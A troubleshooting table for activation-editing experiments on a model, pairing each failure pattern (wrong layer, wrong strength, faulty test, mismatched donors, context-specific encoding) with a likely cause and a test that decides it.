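| Failure pattern | Likely cause | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|
| The transferred edit, the same-context edit and the ceiling all fail | Wrong layer or position | Repeat the ceiling intervention at other layers and positions |
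| The ceiling is low or partial, and the output keeps returning to the old value | Unedited positions still carry that value | Edit more positions, or block access to the old text and measure the ceiling again |
| The target's score rises with strength but stays too low, or the output breaks down | Wrong strength | Vary the strength and track a continuous score |
| The target's score rises clearly but the pass rate does not, or the result changes with the answer layout | Faulty test | Score the same edit in other ways and in other layouts |
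| The edit works on its own task but spoils answers that were already right | Donors differed in more than the concept | Apply it to other rules with the same labels, then rebuild it from matched pairs |
| The edit fails or reverses in a regular way when the context is rearranged | Misidentified attribute | Use cases where two descriptions call for different edits, and choose among the existing vectors accordingly |
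| Same-context edits work, but edits from well-matched donors in other contexts fail at every strength | Context-specific encoding | Swap the contexts' remainders and measure the loss of effect |
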